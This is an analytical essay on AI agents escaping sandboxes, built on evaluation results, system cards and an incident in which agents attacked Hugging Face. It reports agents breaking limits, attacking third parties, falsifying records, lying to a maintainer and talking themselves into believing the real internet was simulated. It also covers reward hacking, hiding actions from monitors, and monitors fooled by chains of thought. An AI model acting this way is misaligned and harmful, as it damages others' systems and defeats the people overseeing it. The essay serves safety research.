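In an experiment, researchers know how many agents met the barrier, including those that stopped. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O’Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes a test that Anthropic now runs on new models before release. Each agent gets a routine task in a deliberately weakened sandbox, and something outside the sandbox would help it finish. The test records whether the agent reaches outside and, if it does, how it behaves there.

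No agent was asked to hack anything, but recent Claude models still reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases. They then misbehaved far less often than earlier models. The researchers call the scenarios "deliberately tempting", so these rates are not estimates for everyday work.

After its own incidents, Anthropic built two more simulations. In one, a capture-the-flag exercise has no solution within scope, and researchers count severely harmful actions such as planting malicious software, deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system. In the other, agents get ordinary software and data tasks that they can't complete without probing or breaking the sandbox's boundary.

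| Model | Severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Attempt to leave the sandbox in ordinary work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The two columns rank the models differently. Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave its sandbox, but it did something severely harmful in a third of the hacking runs. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the model most likely to try to leave, although its chart shows a higher rate for Sonnet 4.6. The company warns against reading much into the exact order, since an AI auditor runs each scenario and adapts it to draw out bad behaviour. Adapting the scenarios probably makes the rates higher than they would be in a fixed test,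 and Anthropic doesn't know how often such conditions arise in practice.

A third simulation copied parts of the Hugging Face attack but made the hacking easy, to test willingness rather than skill. None of these eight models attacked the simulated Hugging Face.

The same model can also behave very differently from one situation to the next. Anthropic replayed three of its real incidents up to the point where the original model was about to do harm, then let other models take the next turn. Opus 5 held back every time in Mythos 5's incident, about half the time in Opus 4.7's, and almost never in the research model's. A single figure for how often Opus 5 takes harmful actions would therefore mean little without a description of the situations tested.

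### When the refusal is clear

Some experiments have found almost no violations. In *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026), researchers asked agents to check how much disk space was free on a server. The agents' credentials worked, but the server displayed a notice denying them access. Every agent stopped and reported the notice, though all of them completed the task when the notice was absent. When the researchers added a claim that the owner had authorised the check, the most capable model went ahead. That isn't obviously wrong, because an owner can make exceptions.

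*The Agent Knew* (2026) tested three models with public weights, gpt-oss, Gemma-4 and Qwen3.8, on customer-service tasks. They broke company policy when they had not checked whether an action was allowed. The researchers then edited the record at 99 decision points to show that the agent had asked about that exact action and been told it was not allowed. Two of the models never took the action, and the third took it once. Zero out of 99 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, but it is far below the rates in Anthropic's simulations.

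One likely reason is that these agents received an explicit answer, while an agent in a leaky sandbox often has to guess what the owner wants. The tasks and models also differ, so this comparison can't prove that the explicit answer caused the difference.

A blocked agent can also keep working without breaking out. The survey of incidents cites a study of refused permissions in which agents ran into a block in 33% of 2,051 trials under a strict policy. Those runs tended to continue until they timed out or produced a wrong solution. This wasted the user's time and money, though it may not have harmed anyone else's systems.

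### What the newest system cards report

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has the most detailed comparison of two generations, Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. In the first three rows below, both models ran at maximum reasoning effort. OpenAI ran all these tests without the extra protections it adds to its products.

| Test | What counts as a failure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
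| A safety reviewer has refused an action | Retrying it or getting round the reviewer | 5% | 0% |
| The agent has met an access error or a warning | Looking for a way round it | 64% | 19% |
| The hardest ExploitGym tasks, with a second flag planted in the test's own machinery | A substantial attack on the planted flag | 55.4% | 0% |
| Workplace tasks that have a safe route | Any unintended harmful outcome | 18.8% | 3.4% |

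The top two rows again suggest that clarity matters. The reviewer tells the agent that it has refused the action and not to try anything similar, whereas an access error may explain very little. Sol worked around the errors about 13 times as often as it defied the reviewer. It usually defied the reviewer by sending nearly the same command again, and it exploited a gap in the reviewer's setup in only 0.3% of cases.

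OpenAI planted the flags in response to the Hugging Face attack. Getting one takes about as much work as an easier ExploitGym task, and no rule explicitly forbids it. Astra solved its assigned problem only 1.3% of the time but still left the planted flags alone, which shows that being stuck doesn't force an agent to cheat. OpenAI cautions that the test involved only two planted services in one unusual kind of task. On its launch page for the model, OpenAI gives Sol's rate as 48% instead of 55.4%, perhaps because it used a different effort setting.

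On a narrower measure in the workplace tests, Sol circumvented a restriction in just 0.4% of tasks, compared with 64% after an access error or warning in the other test. The two results are compatible because every workplace task could be completed safely, while each run in the other test started when the agent had already hit a barrier.

OpenAI also replayed more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own staff to predict how Astra would behave in daily use. Astra received about 53% fewer flags than Sol for more serious misbehaviour. OpenAI describes such behaviour as very rare overall, but says Astra still sometimes used privileged access without clear approval.

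To stop safely, a blocked agent also has to be honest. A test that counts only break-ins would record dishonest responses as good behaviour. OpenAI gave models questions that would normally need a search tool and made the tool unavailable. Sol failed to mention that the tool was unavailable ten times as often as Astra. *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?* (2026), by researchers at JPMorgan Chase, likewise found that agents made things up, including error codes, when their rules left them no honest response.

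Claude's system cards also give rates from monitoring inside Anthropic. The company caught Opus 5 trying to get around safety filters or network restrictions, or more rarely to access a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. Anthropic calls this comparable to the rate for Mythos 5, which did something severely harmful in 82% of the simulated hacking runs. For Mythos 5.1, it also reports a rate of unwanted actions below 0.01%.

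Part of the gap again comes from different denominators. If a completion is one response by the model, a long task may contain a thousand of them. If one response in 10,000 were bad and these were spread evenly, almost one such task in ten would be affected. The real share is probably much lower because bad actions tend to cluster in a few runs, but a user would want to know the rate per task.

A rate of zero in a test may not hold in other settings. Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave its sandbox in Anthropic's simulation, but an outside partner saw it exploit a sandbox flaw to read files it was not supposed to reach. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity.

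### Models that notice the test

Any improvement in these scores could partly reflect models getting better at recognising tests. The problem is worse in Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which are the same underlying model according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal states to check whether it treated a situation as a test and let that affect a real choice. This happened in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

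These figures appear in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a critique on LessWrong. Its main complaint is that Anthropic hardly estimates how this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or even in which direction.

It is unclear which way a model's suspicion that it is being tested skews the scores. A model that suspects a test may behave better than it would in real work, so the test would understate the risk. But in Anthropic's simulated hacking exercise, models did severe harm only in runs where they had written that something about the situation was fake. Noticing the test may have made them behave worse, so the scores could overstate the risk. Until developers measure the effect, adjusting the scores up or down by default would be a mistake.

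### Do more capable models do it more?

Newer, more capable models mostly behaved better in the controlled tests, which suggests that ability alone doesn't drive this behaviour. Astra is far better at hacking than Sol, yet it behaved better on every measure in the table. The rate of attempts to leave the sandbox fell from around half or more with the Claude 4.6 models to zero with Mythos 5.1. *Section 4a*, a summary of Anthropic's safety assessment of Mythos Preview, reports that the model cheated less than all its predecessors on impossible coding problems.

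Mythos 5 is the obvious exception. It is newer and more capable than the Opus 4 models, but it behaved much worse than any of them in the hacking exercise. The research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was also highly capable. Capability evidently doesn't determine how willing a model is to cross a boundary, and developers can make a model more or less willing to do so.

Ability does determine how many attempts succeed, and therefore how many get noticed. According to the same summary, Mythos Preview tried to get round network restrictions in about 0.05% of training episodes and succeeded in about 0.01%. A record of successes alone would have missed about four in five attempts. The older OpenAI models that failed to publish their NanoGPT results also caused no incident, but they were willing to leave the sandbox.

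This means that a clean record says little about a weak model, and that break-ins can become more common even as models become better behaved. Suppose an older and a newer model each meet 1,000 barriers:

| | Attempts to get past | Share that succeed | Break-ins |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Older model | 300 | 2% | 6 |
| Newer model | 100 | 30% | 30 |

In this made-up case, the newer model tries to break in a third as often as the older one but causes five times as many break-ins. The newer model's developer would have to cut attempts from 100 to fewer than 20 to bring break-ins below the older model's six, or the owners of the systems would have to make them harder to get into.

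## Where does the habit come from?

To reduce break-in attempts, developers need to know why agents make them. OpenAI attributes its own models' attempts to training that sometimes rewarded them for getting past a barrier.

In reinforcement learning, a model in training attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and the developer's software adjusts the model to act more often as it did in the high-scoring ones. The grader may be a program that checks only the result, such as whether repaired code passes its tests. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), a study of programming agents, points out that such training reinforces a trick that satisfies the grader just as it would a real solution.

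### Two agents that earned a reward

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI searched its training records for similar behaviour. One agent had to recreate a software library and was only supposed to send inputs to the hidden original and look at the outputs. The agent found a flaw in the testing setup, used it to reach the original, and copied the original into its submission.

Another agent had to publish a post on a practice social media site and make the post's "updated" time show a particular moment in April 2025. The interface had no way to set the time. The agent explored its environment, found that its browser had administrator rights, used them to become an administrator of the machine, and changed the time.

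Both agents received a positive reward. The post task apparently had no solution within the interface, but the library task had an honest one, which the agent skipped, so removing impossible tasks from training would not have been enough. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) separates reward hacks that exploit a badly chosen reward from those that exploit gaps in the environment. OpenAI's two cases are mainly of the second type. The requests for a working library and a correct time were reasonable, but the environments allowed routes OpenAI had not intended.

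Other developers have seen milder versions of the library case. *Maco-RL* (2026) reports that models in early training looked up the fix in a project's version history, or copied code from a leftover folder instead of writing it themselves as they were supposed to. OpenAI says most of the cheating it sees is of this simple kind.

But OpenAI also found that agents increasingly probed the systems around them over part of a training run, for example by inspecting network settings or testing the limits of their tools. That run fed into the internal research model behind the Hugging Face attack. Agents were especially likely to probe when a tool or connection they expected was missing or broken.

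OpenAI says only that reinforcing this behaviour "may have contributed" to what the model did in July. That caution is justified, because a rising rate within one run fits the explanation, but the agents might also have probed more because they got better at finding things to probe. A stronger test would train the same model twice and reward out-of-scope routes in only one of the runs. Wijk and colleagues could not check the explanation because training was outside their scope, so the causal account is OpenAI's own.

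Some outside research supports the mechanism. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which Qi and colleagues trained agents in deliberately vulnerable environments. In simulations, the agents then attacked third parties' systems to get higher rewards. This shows that training of this kind can produce such attacks, though not that it produced the real attack.

### When breaking out pays

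Suppose a task has no permitted solution, but an out-of-scope route works 2% of the time. A correct answer earns a reward of 1, and anything else earns 0, including an honest report that the task is impossible.

If the agent tries that route 1,000 times, it is rewarded about 20 times, but it is never rewarded for stopping honestly. Only out-of-scope attempts are ever rewarded, so training makes them more likely. The agent doesn't have to do this calculation or even know that it is in training.

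Now suppose a justified stop earns 0.3. Stopping beats the out-of-scope route, which earns only 0.02 on average, so training favours stopping.

An impossible task can look just like a hard one. Suppose an agent has a 25% chance of properly solving a hard task if it keeps working. If neither the agent nor the grader can tell that the task is possible, stopping earns a reward of 0.3, while working earns 0.25 on average. The agent learns to quit, so the developer loses the 25% chance of a solution.

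A better grader, which rewards stopping only when the task is actually impossible, reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If half of the tasks that look alike to the agent are impossible, the average reward is 0.15 for stopping and 0.125 for working, so the agent still quits all of them. It keeps working only if fewer than about 45% are impossible.

The developer could instead lower the reward for stopping to 0.1, which is more than the out-of-scope route earns but less than honest work earns. This stops working once the agent becomes good at breaking in. If the route succeeds 30% of the time, it earns more than honest work on the hard task. Any reward for stopping large enough to outweigh it would also make the agent quit hard tasks.

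The developer can also penalise the agent for trying the route. Let *p* be the chance that the route succeeds, *s* the reward for stopping, and *c* a penalty that the grader imposes with probability *q* whenever the agent tries the route, whether or not it works. Trying the route then earns *p* − *qc* on average, so stopping earns more when *qc* is greater than *p* − *s*.

| Chance the route works | Chance of a penalty | Penalty needed if stopping earns 0 | Penalty needed if stopping earns 0.1 |
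| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 10% | More than 0.2 | None |
| 30% | 10% | More than 3 | More than 2 |
| 30% | 50% | More than 0.6 | More than 0.4 |

If the grader catches only one attempt in ten and stopping earns nothing, the penalty for a skilled agent has to be more than three times the reward for a correct answer.

An agent can also avoid penalties by hiding what it did. With a penalty of 1 and a 50% chance of being caught, the 30% route earns −0.2 on average. If the agent cuts that chance to 5% by hiding its actions, the route earns 0.25, so training favours breaking in and hiding it. Rewards for honesty can also go wrong. Phan and colleagues mention that Anthropic undid a training run after agents learned, among other things, to collect an honesty reward by adding excessive disclaimers.

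The example also suggests that agents will take shortcuts more often as honest work gets harder. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) found this in all 13 models tested. The harder versions of the tasks offered the same shortcuts, but honest solutions typically took 23 steps instead of 12. OpenAI's o3 exploited a shortcut in 11.8% of the standard tasks and 19.6% of the harder ones. Claude Opus 4.5 went from 0% to 1.2%, a change too small to mean much by itself.

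### Why broken tasks stay in training

OpenAI tries to repair faulty training tasks, but it says that unstable infrastructure and subtle misconfigurations, combined with the scale of its training, make it difficult to ensure that every task can be solved as intended. For example, a working task may become impossible while a server is down.

Some impossible tasks are also hard to recognise. ExploitGym's developers can show that a task is possible by finding one working attack, but they have to rule out every attack to show that it is impossible, so they can only estimate how many of the benchmark's tasks are impossible.

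Even researchers who make tasks impossible on purpose have trouble controlling how the tasks are broken. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) used a benchmark that makes ordinary programming tasks impossible by changing their tests. The paper had to exclude 54 of 348 tasks in one set and 66 of 348 in another, about one in six overall, because the changed test files had unintended faults.

Leaked answers are a separate problem. *Coding or Cheating?* explains how they get into programming tasks. Developers copy a real project and rewind it to a point before someone fixed a bug, and if they do this carelessly, the later fix stays in the project's history. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes using an agent to search training environments for leaks and other weaknesses. The agent found many that the team's usual clean-up had missed, and the team repeated the process until it found no more. This seems sensible,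 but a more capable model might still find weaknesses that this agent missed.

Developers generally want agents to persist, because difficult problems often take many failed attempts, but training agents to give up sooner could make them less likely to exploit these faults. An agent that has failed 50 times may be close to a proof or may be working on something impossible, and its record so far can look the same in both cases. Training that rewards the agent for continuing when it is close to a proof may also teach it to continue when the task is impossible.

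Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* argues that such training gives models goals at several levels: to succeed at the current task, to do the sorts of things that helped before, and to gain generally useful abilities. The two training examples support the second most directly, since OpenAI rewarded a particular way of getting past an obstacle.

### Other possible causes

Reward is not the only candidate. The explanations below can all be partly true, but they lead to different expectations.

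| Possible main cause | What we would expect to see |
| --- | --- |
| Reward for getting past barriers | More of it as reinforcement learning goes on, and less after developers fix tasks and graders |
| Imitation of human hackers and puzzle-solvers | Similar rates in models that learned from the same text, whatever their later training |
| Over-literal obedience to instructions to keep trying | Little of it without such instructions, or where a rule forbids the route |
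| Generalisation from training agents to collaborate | Notes and favours between agents, but no extra break-ins by agents working alone |
| Weak training on limits | Good behaviour in situations the training covered, and bad behaviour elsewhere |

**Obedience** to instructions fits some cases well. Irregular urged agents in its prompts to find a way to proceed, and the UK institute told its agents not to give up. Obedience also fits the social media task, whose instructions said the time "must read" a certain value. It fits the Hugging Face attack much less well, because those agents worked hard to get around the rule that they could use only the named vulnerability.

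Phan and colleagues tested the effect of instructions by adding reminders such as "Don't cheat!" to their tasks. The reminders could reduce cheating substantially but did not reliably prevent it, and one model cheated more when told to submit its own work. The behaviour therefore depends only partly on how the instructions are worded.

Another developer reported a case without any such instruction. *Let It Flow* (2025), which describes the training of an agent model called ROME, reports that during reinforcement learning an agent opened an unauthorised connection from Alibaba's cloud to an outside computer. The developers also found that processors meant for training were mining cryptocurrency. No prompt asked for either. The developers describe both as side effects of reinforcement learning, but it is hard to see how mining would have helped the agent with a task. Human intruders often mine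 cryptocurrency on computers they break into, so imitation may explain the mining better than reward.

The habit could come from imitation, since models learn from human writing that includes accounts of hacking and advice on solving puzzles. Thaman compared two DeepSeek models that share their design and their initial training on text. DeepSeek-V3 then learned mainly from example answers, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero went straight to reinforcement learning. V3 exploited shortcuts in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero in 13.9%. If their shared training text were the main cause, the rates should have been closer.

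Thaman acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect. V3's example answers may have taught it restraint, in which case reinforcement learning would account for only part of the gap. Reinforcement learning also evidently doesn't necessarily produce this behaviour, since the Claude 4.5 models were trained with it too and exploited no shortcuts in the standard tasks.

A detail from the July attack also suggests that the agents had learned from their own training. Many of them wanted to falsify the records of their actions but showed no interest in falsifying their chains of thought, though a scorer with the full record could have read those too. Wijk and colleagues aren't sure why, but they raise the possibility that the agents had learned not to worry about scorers reading their chains of thought, because OpenAI tries to avoid training on them.

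Imitation and reward probably work together. Training can only reinforce behavior that a model shows at least occasionally, and human writing is an obvious source of first attempts. A team from Anthropic and Redwood Research that included Hubinger (2025) set up this sequence deliberately by giving a model knowledge of reward hacks and then training it on real programming tasks from Anthropic. The model learned to hack the rewards. It also attempted sabotage when used as a programming agent, which went well beyond the hacks it had read about.

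**Collaboration.** OpenAI trains its models to work with other agents through an official tool, and believes this training led them to leave each other unauthorised notes. In one training run that fed into the internal research model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but more serious forms, such as sharing data, rose sharply.

Collaboration training could explain why some agents gave up their own chance of success in July to help others, which reward for solving one's own task does not explain. One agent still had a very large budget when it agreed to end its run for an experiment, reasoning "Sacrifice rational." It already thought its own chances were poor, but it gained nothing by stopping early. Collaboration training doesn't explain why one agent tried to get out of its sandbox on 8 May, before the first note, or why another broke out to publish its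 NanoGPT results. It accounts better for how the behaviour spread than for how it began.

The habit may come partly from weak training on limits. OpenAI's plans after the attack include more training on unauthorised access and harm to third parties, which suggests that its earlier training had gaps. The results from *CheatBench*, which gives agents difficult assignments in ten categories and leaves opportunities to cheat, are consistent with such gaps. GPT-6 Sol cheated at least 90% of the time in six categories but never in software engineering, where cheating means looking for the existing fix. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in five categories but cheated 62% of the time in mathematical research.

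Looking up the existing fix is one of the shortcuts developers know best. OpenAI may well have trained its models specifically not to do it, without that training carrying over to other kinds of cheating. Weak limits would explain why nothing held an agent back from attacking a sandbox, but not why it spent an hour trying.

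## Do the agents know they are crossing a line?

An agent with weak training on limits might be unable to recognise a limit, or might recognise it and still be willing to cross it. The difference matters to developers because a clearer rule helps an agent that has misunderstood the limit but may do little for one that already knows about it. Here, an agent knows about a limit if it has the information and can use it when choosing what to do, whether or not it knows things as a person does. The main evidence is the agents' chains of thought, parts of which OpenAI, Anthropic and the outside investigators have published.

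### Four patterns in the reasoning

Many agents in the Hugging Face attack wrote that they were out of bounds but continued. OpenAI quotes one that noted it was attacking a third party with a leaked credential, called this "arguably unauthorized", and added "Yet goal solution." Wijk and colleagues quote another that acknowledged breaking into outside infrastructure was beyond its scope, then reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few agents had doubts and limited what they did, but did not stop. One had a key that could restart or delete Hugging Face's machines and decided to do neither, but kept using stolen credentials.

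In Anthropic's tests, some models decided instead that their surroundings were staged. When Claude Mythos 5 encountered PyPI's protection against automated sign-ups, it wrote that this "smells like the REAL internet". In its next step it judged that uploading its package to the real PyPI would be "NOT okay", but then convinced itself again that it was in a simulation. According to Anthropic, its reasons included the websites' security certificates, which were genuine but vouched for by organisations it did not recognise, and the date, 2026, which it took as proof of staging. It later assumed that the security scanners installing its package were scripted characters.

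Other agents took a peer's message, or the lack of one, as permission. One that wanted to run code on Hugging Face's systems wrote, "We should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm", and paused. Another agent, which had no authority to approve the action, then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline. The first agent dropped its objection and wrote, "Wow crucial: GO authorization arrived!" In another case, an agent with credentials for a cloud service saw that nobody on the board had asked others to hold off, and concluded that it was free to find out what they gave access to.

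Some agents declined. One called the others' work "clearly unethical" and wrote, "We won't." Another recognised that the group was hacking infrastructure and wrote, "We should not." A third had found access to an email account and considered writing politely to the owner of a restricted dataset. It worried that this might be social engineering, which means manipulating people to gain access, so it asked the board for consent or a veto. The agent 38148c vetoed the email, and the first agent obeyed. The veto was very odd, because 38148c had itself shared the exposed Hugging Face credentials.

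### Most joined, and none told a person

Few agents refused. Over 90% of the agents that had long been active on the board joined the attack, and Wijk and colleagues conclude that agents realised it was out of scope and unethical.

The evidence that agents knew they were crossing a line is weaker than the evidence that they took part, because the investigators looked for awareness in only 10 to 30 transcripts. In these, agents often wrote that what they or others were doing was unintended, and none concluded that attacking Hugging Face was an intended part of the task. This does not establish that over 90% of the agents individually recognised the line and crossed it. However, the instructions told agents to use only the named vulnerability, and agents discussed that rule extensively, so most of them probably knew the rule.

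The investigators also scanned all of their roughly 1,300 transcripts for agents that considered alerting a human to the hacking or cheating. They found between three and six, and none did so. One thought about reporting exposed credentials but decided this wasn't its task. Another wrote, "We can notify? No user." Some posted their concerns on the message board, including one that called for urgent containment after seeing a private key in some logs.

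The test gave the agents no obvious way to reach a person. They searched for days for ways into other systems but did not look for a way to contact anyone.

### What the text can prove

A model's chain of thought may not contain the real causes of its actions. Human writing includes many stories about hackers who have second thoughts. A model trained on those stories might write "is this ethical?" because the question fits the situation, without it affecting what the model does next.

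Researchers often test how faithful a model's chain of thought is by adding a hint to a question, such as a professor's supposed opinion. If the model switches to the suggested answer, they check whether its chain of thought mentions the hint. In *Lie to Me* (2026), reasoning models acknowledged hints 70% or 83% of the time, depending on which automatic classifier judged the text. They acknowledged hints that applied social pressure less often than hints that involved breaking rules. If the same is true of agents on a message board, they may have followed the crowd more often than they acknowledged. *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, a commentary from the think tank cep, cites other research in which disclosure rates were mostly below 20%.

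These figures may make chains of thought look worse than they are. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. However, its experiments tested small and medium-sized models on multiple-choice questions, a very different setting from an agent several days into a hacking test. The final answer can reveal much less than the reasoning. A rough keyword count in *Lie to Me* found that the model GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged hints in 93% of its chains of thought and in none of its answers.

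A more direct test is to change what the model has written and see whether it acts differently. Anthropic did this with its unreleased research model. Researchers inserted a statement into the model's reasoning at the point where it had recognised a real company, then let it continue for up to ten actions. The model backed off every time after a statement that the situation was real, 14% of the time after a neutral statement, and never after a statement that the internet was simulated. So the written reasoning can influence the model's actions, at least when researchers supply the words.

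Claude Opus 4.7's own explanation also predicted its behaviour well. It had written that the company it was attacking was real but belonged to the exercise. If it meant this, further proof that the company was real should make no difference, while a sign that the attack was unauthorised should stop it. Anthropic edited the record to test both:

| What researchers added | Replays in which Opus 4.7 still engaged with the company's site |
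| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 69% |
| A record showing that the business was years old | 67% |
| A banner on the site forbidding access | 23%, nearly all of it only reading |
| A note from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

Chains of thought can also give useful warning. OpenAI says its current monitoring system, which reads them, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach at Hugging Face. cep is less hopeful and argues that a signal that appears across millions of runs has no usable hit rate. It is not surprised that OpenAI's first useful leads came from its infrastructure instead. But OpenAI wasn't running such monitors on these tests, so the incident is poor evidence that they would have failed.

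Mythos 5's case gives a better reason for doubt. One of Anthropic's monitors, itself an AI model, flagged only about 1% of the actions in the record of that incident, because it accepted Mythos 5's claims that everything was simulated and concluded that no real harm was possible. When researchers removed the chain of thought and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%. But the monitor would probably have missed the research model's incident if that model had not written about the harm it had caused.

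Outsiders also see only a selection of the agents' reasoning. Wijk and colleagues' private report to OpenAI had more than 100 verbatim excerpts, but OpenAI allowed only thirty in the public version, so they paraphrased some of the others. A LessWrong commentator objects in *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* that OpenAI's own report contains essentially no verbatim reasoning, although the company's shorter summary includes more than a dozen excerpts.

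The selection also depended on the investigators' AI agents. Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reports that Greenblatt found these agents' analysis "often missing key details, wrong", and presents this as a problem for OpenAI's plan to have AI monitor chains of thought. The comparison isn't exact, because flagging one suspicious action is probably easier than reconstructing a six-day incident. The published excerpts are good evidence that each of the four patterns occurred, but they don't show how common each was.

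### Did Mythos 5 believe it was in a simulation?

An agent might treat the real internet as fake for at least three reasons. It may have drawn a reasonable inference, since Anthropic's prompt said there was no internet access and hacking exercises often include realistic details. It may have weighed the evidence and made an honest mistake. Or it may have settled on that conclusion because it could then continue with the task.

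At first, it was reasonable to infer from the prompt that the environment was simulated. Training may have made the model more inclined to think so, because many of Anthropic's training environments are simulated. The company suspects that this biases its models towards assuming a simulation whenever they are unsure.

To see whether Mythos 5 could recognise signs of the real internet, Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each result from the incident in isolation. The copies judged 79% of the results to be from real systems, whereas the model had clearly done so for about 1% during the incident. However, the copies had not seen the prompt, which was the best reason to suspect a simulation. A fairer test would give a fresh copy the prompt and all the evidence, but no task to finish. If that copy also concluded that the internet was fake, the original model's inference would look reasonable;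 if it didn't, the wish to continue the task would be a likelier explanation for that inference.

Mythos 5's behavior in a second experiment is harder to explain as an honest mistake. Researchers replayed its work from the point where it was about to commit to its plan, adding signs that the internet was real. It then wrote that its target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it still took actions outside its sandbox in about 45%, the same as before. In one replay, it wrote that it was looking at either the real package index or a very complete simulation, and was "proceeding regardless".

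If Mythos 5 had merely misread the evidence, it should have become more careful once it saw that it might be wrong. But it stopped uploading the package by its original route only when researchers added a line stating outright that the server was live on the public internet. Even then, in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to upload the package. It apparently would not knowingly attack a real system, but it was willing to risk attacking one.

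The agent's answers to questions also changed in a way that suited its plan. Researchers paused the record at many points and asked whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after committing to the plan, it acknowledged that they might in up to 88% of its answers. By the time it published the package, it acknowledged this in almost none, although it had seen many more signs by then that it was on the real internet.

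When Mythos 5 conceded a small chance of harm, the researchers asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases it withdrew the concession and insisted that everything was simulated. It stopped or scaled back in only 7%. It was also about twice as likely to acknowledge possible harm when told that its answer was private (27% compared with 13%). At least some of its answers therefore can't have been honest reports of a settled belief.

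The model may not have been certain that the internet was real. Anthropic found no evidence that it was explicitly aware of being misleading. Tools that translate a model's internal states into words sometimes picked up signs that the internet was real while the model was writing that it was fake. But these tools can produce false descriptions, and Anthropic treats the result as weak evidence.

The best explanation for Mythos 5 seems to be that a reasonable inference grew into a convenient conclusion. The research model comes closer to an honest mistake, because it tested at length whether the internet was real before wrongly deciding that it was a replica. It too was biased. It read 31% of the evidence as pointing to a real internet, while a separate copy read 66% that way. But when researchers confronted it with this, it conceded at least some bias every time. Opus 4.7 knew the company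 was real but almost never asked whether it had permission to attack it. When researchers asked who had authorised the attack, it always admitted that it had no permission.

UK AISI's cases are less clear. The institute says it can't yet be certain when its agents understood they were acting in the real world, and that its analysis so far "presents a mixed picture". It had given the agents internet access on purpose, so a false statement that they had no access probably can't explain what they did.

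The agent that lied to a software maintainer also edited its earlier activity to look harmless, which suggests it expected people to object. But an agent might do the same if it thought the maintainer was a character in the exercise. Mythos 5 reasoned similarly in Anthropic's later simulation of such incidents. In 24% of the runs in which it did something severely harmful, it accepted that the infrastructure was real but decided that the people or companies it met were bots or actors.

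## Is this the pursuit of a goal, or only a wide search?

Whether an agent knows it is crossing a line or has convinced itself that no line exists, something must keep it working at the obstacle. It may be pursuing a goal, or it may only be trying one thing after another until something works. Removing the options within reach should stop a simple search, but an agent with a goal may find options nobody thought to remove. If the goal outlasts the task, the agent may do this again while working on something else.

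### Romeo and the iron filings

In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), William James compared iron filings with Romeo to show what distinguishes the pursuit of a goal. Filings fly towards a magnet, but if a card covers it, they press against the card and never go round its edge. Romeo heads for Juliet just as directly, but if a wall stands in his way, he climbs it or finds another route. The filings have a fixed path and reach the magnet only by luck, whereas "with the lover it is the end which is fixed". James regarded choosing the means to a future end as the mark of a mind.

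Goal-directedness, in this tradition, is the degree to which an end that stays fixed while the means vary explains what something does.

James also described a case that makes the test look too easy to pass. If an experimenter puts acid on the right knee of a headless frog, the frog wipes it off with its right foot. If the experimenter then amputates that foot, the frog will often use the left one. Some physiologists concluded that the spinal cord is intelligent. James left the question open, but observed elsewhere in the book that such a frog's movements are almost as regular as a jumping jack's. Switching to another means after a failure may therefore require only a simple mechanism.

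In 1943 the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow argued in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* that machines could have purposes too. They traced purposeful behaviour to feedback, in which a system measures how far it is from its target and corrects its course accordingly, as a torpedo does when it steers by the sound of a ship.

The philosophers Richard Braithwaite and Ernest Nagel later looked for the outward signs of a goal. One was plasticity, the ability to reach the same end from different starting points and by different paths. Another was persistence, which for Nagel meant making up for disturbances along the way.

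But a ball in a bowl seems to have both properties. It rolls to the bottom wherever someone drops it, and it rolls back if someone pushes it. Nagel replied that in a goal-directed system, the disturbance and the correction must be able to vary independently, whereas a ball's displacement fixes the force that returns it. This condition excludes the ball but not the thermostat, which has a separate sensor and heater, though hardly anyone thinks a thermostat wants a warm room.

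The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that we may say something has a goal whenever this helps us predict what it will do. He was content to include the thermostat, although saying it has a goal helps little, because we can predict its behaviour just as well from its wiring. Saying that a chess program has a goal helps a great deal. A realist replies that a system has a goal only if it contains a representation of the desired outcome and that representation causes its behaviour.

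*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) finds problems with applying either approach to AI, and concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. It proposes instead studying how goal-directed behaviour emerges among many interacting agents, a method that would suit a message board with 1,200 agents.

Language-model agents meet the realist's demand that a goal be represented in the agent, but in an unusual way, because their task is written in the text they read at every round. Anthropic's replays of its own incidents showed that changing that text can change what the agents do. So an agent can represent a goal without having one of its own. A goal of the model's own would have to come from its training and show up regardless of the task it was given.

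### What a search can do

A search tries options from a given set until one passes a test. That test resembles a goal, so searching and pursuing a goal have something in common. They differ in how the agent chooses what to try and in whether it treats the set of options as fixed.

In the grid below, an agent at A must reach G by moving up, down, left or right. The # squares are wall.

```
.   .   .   .   .
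A   .   #   .   G
.   .   #   .   .
```

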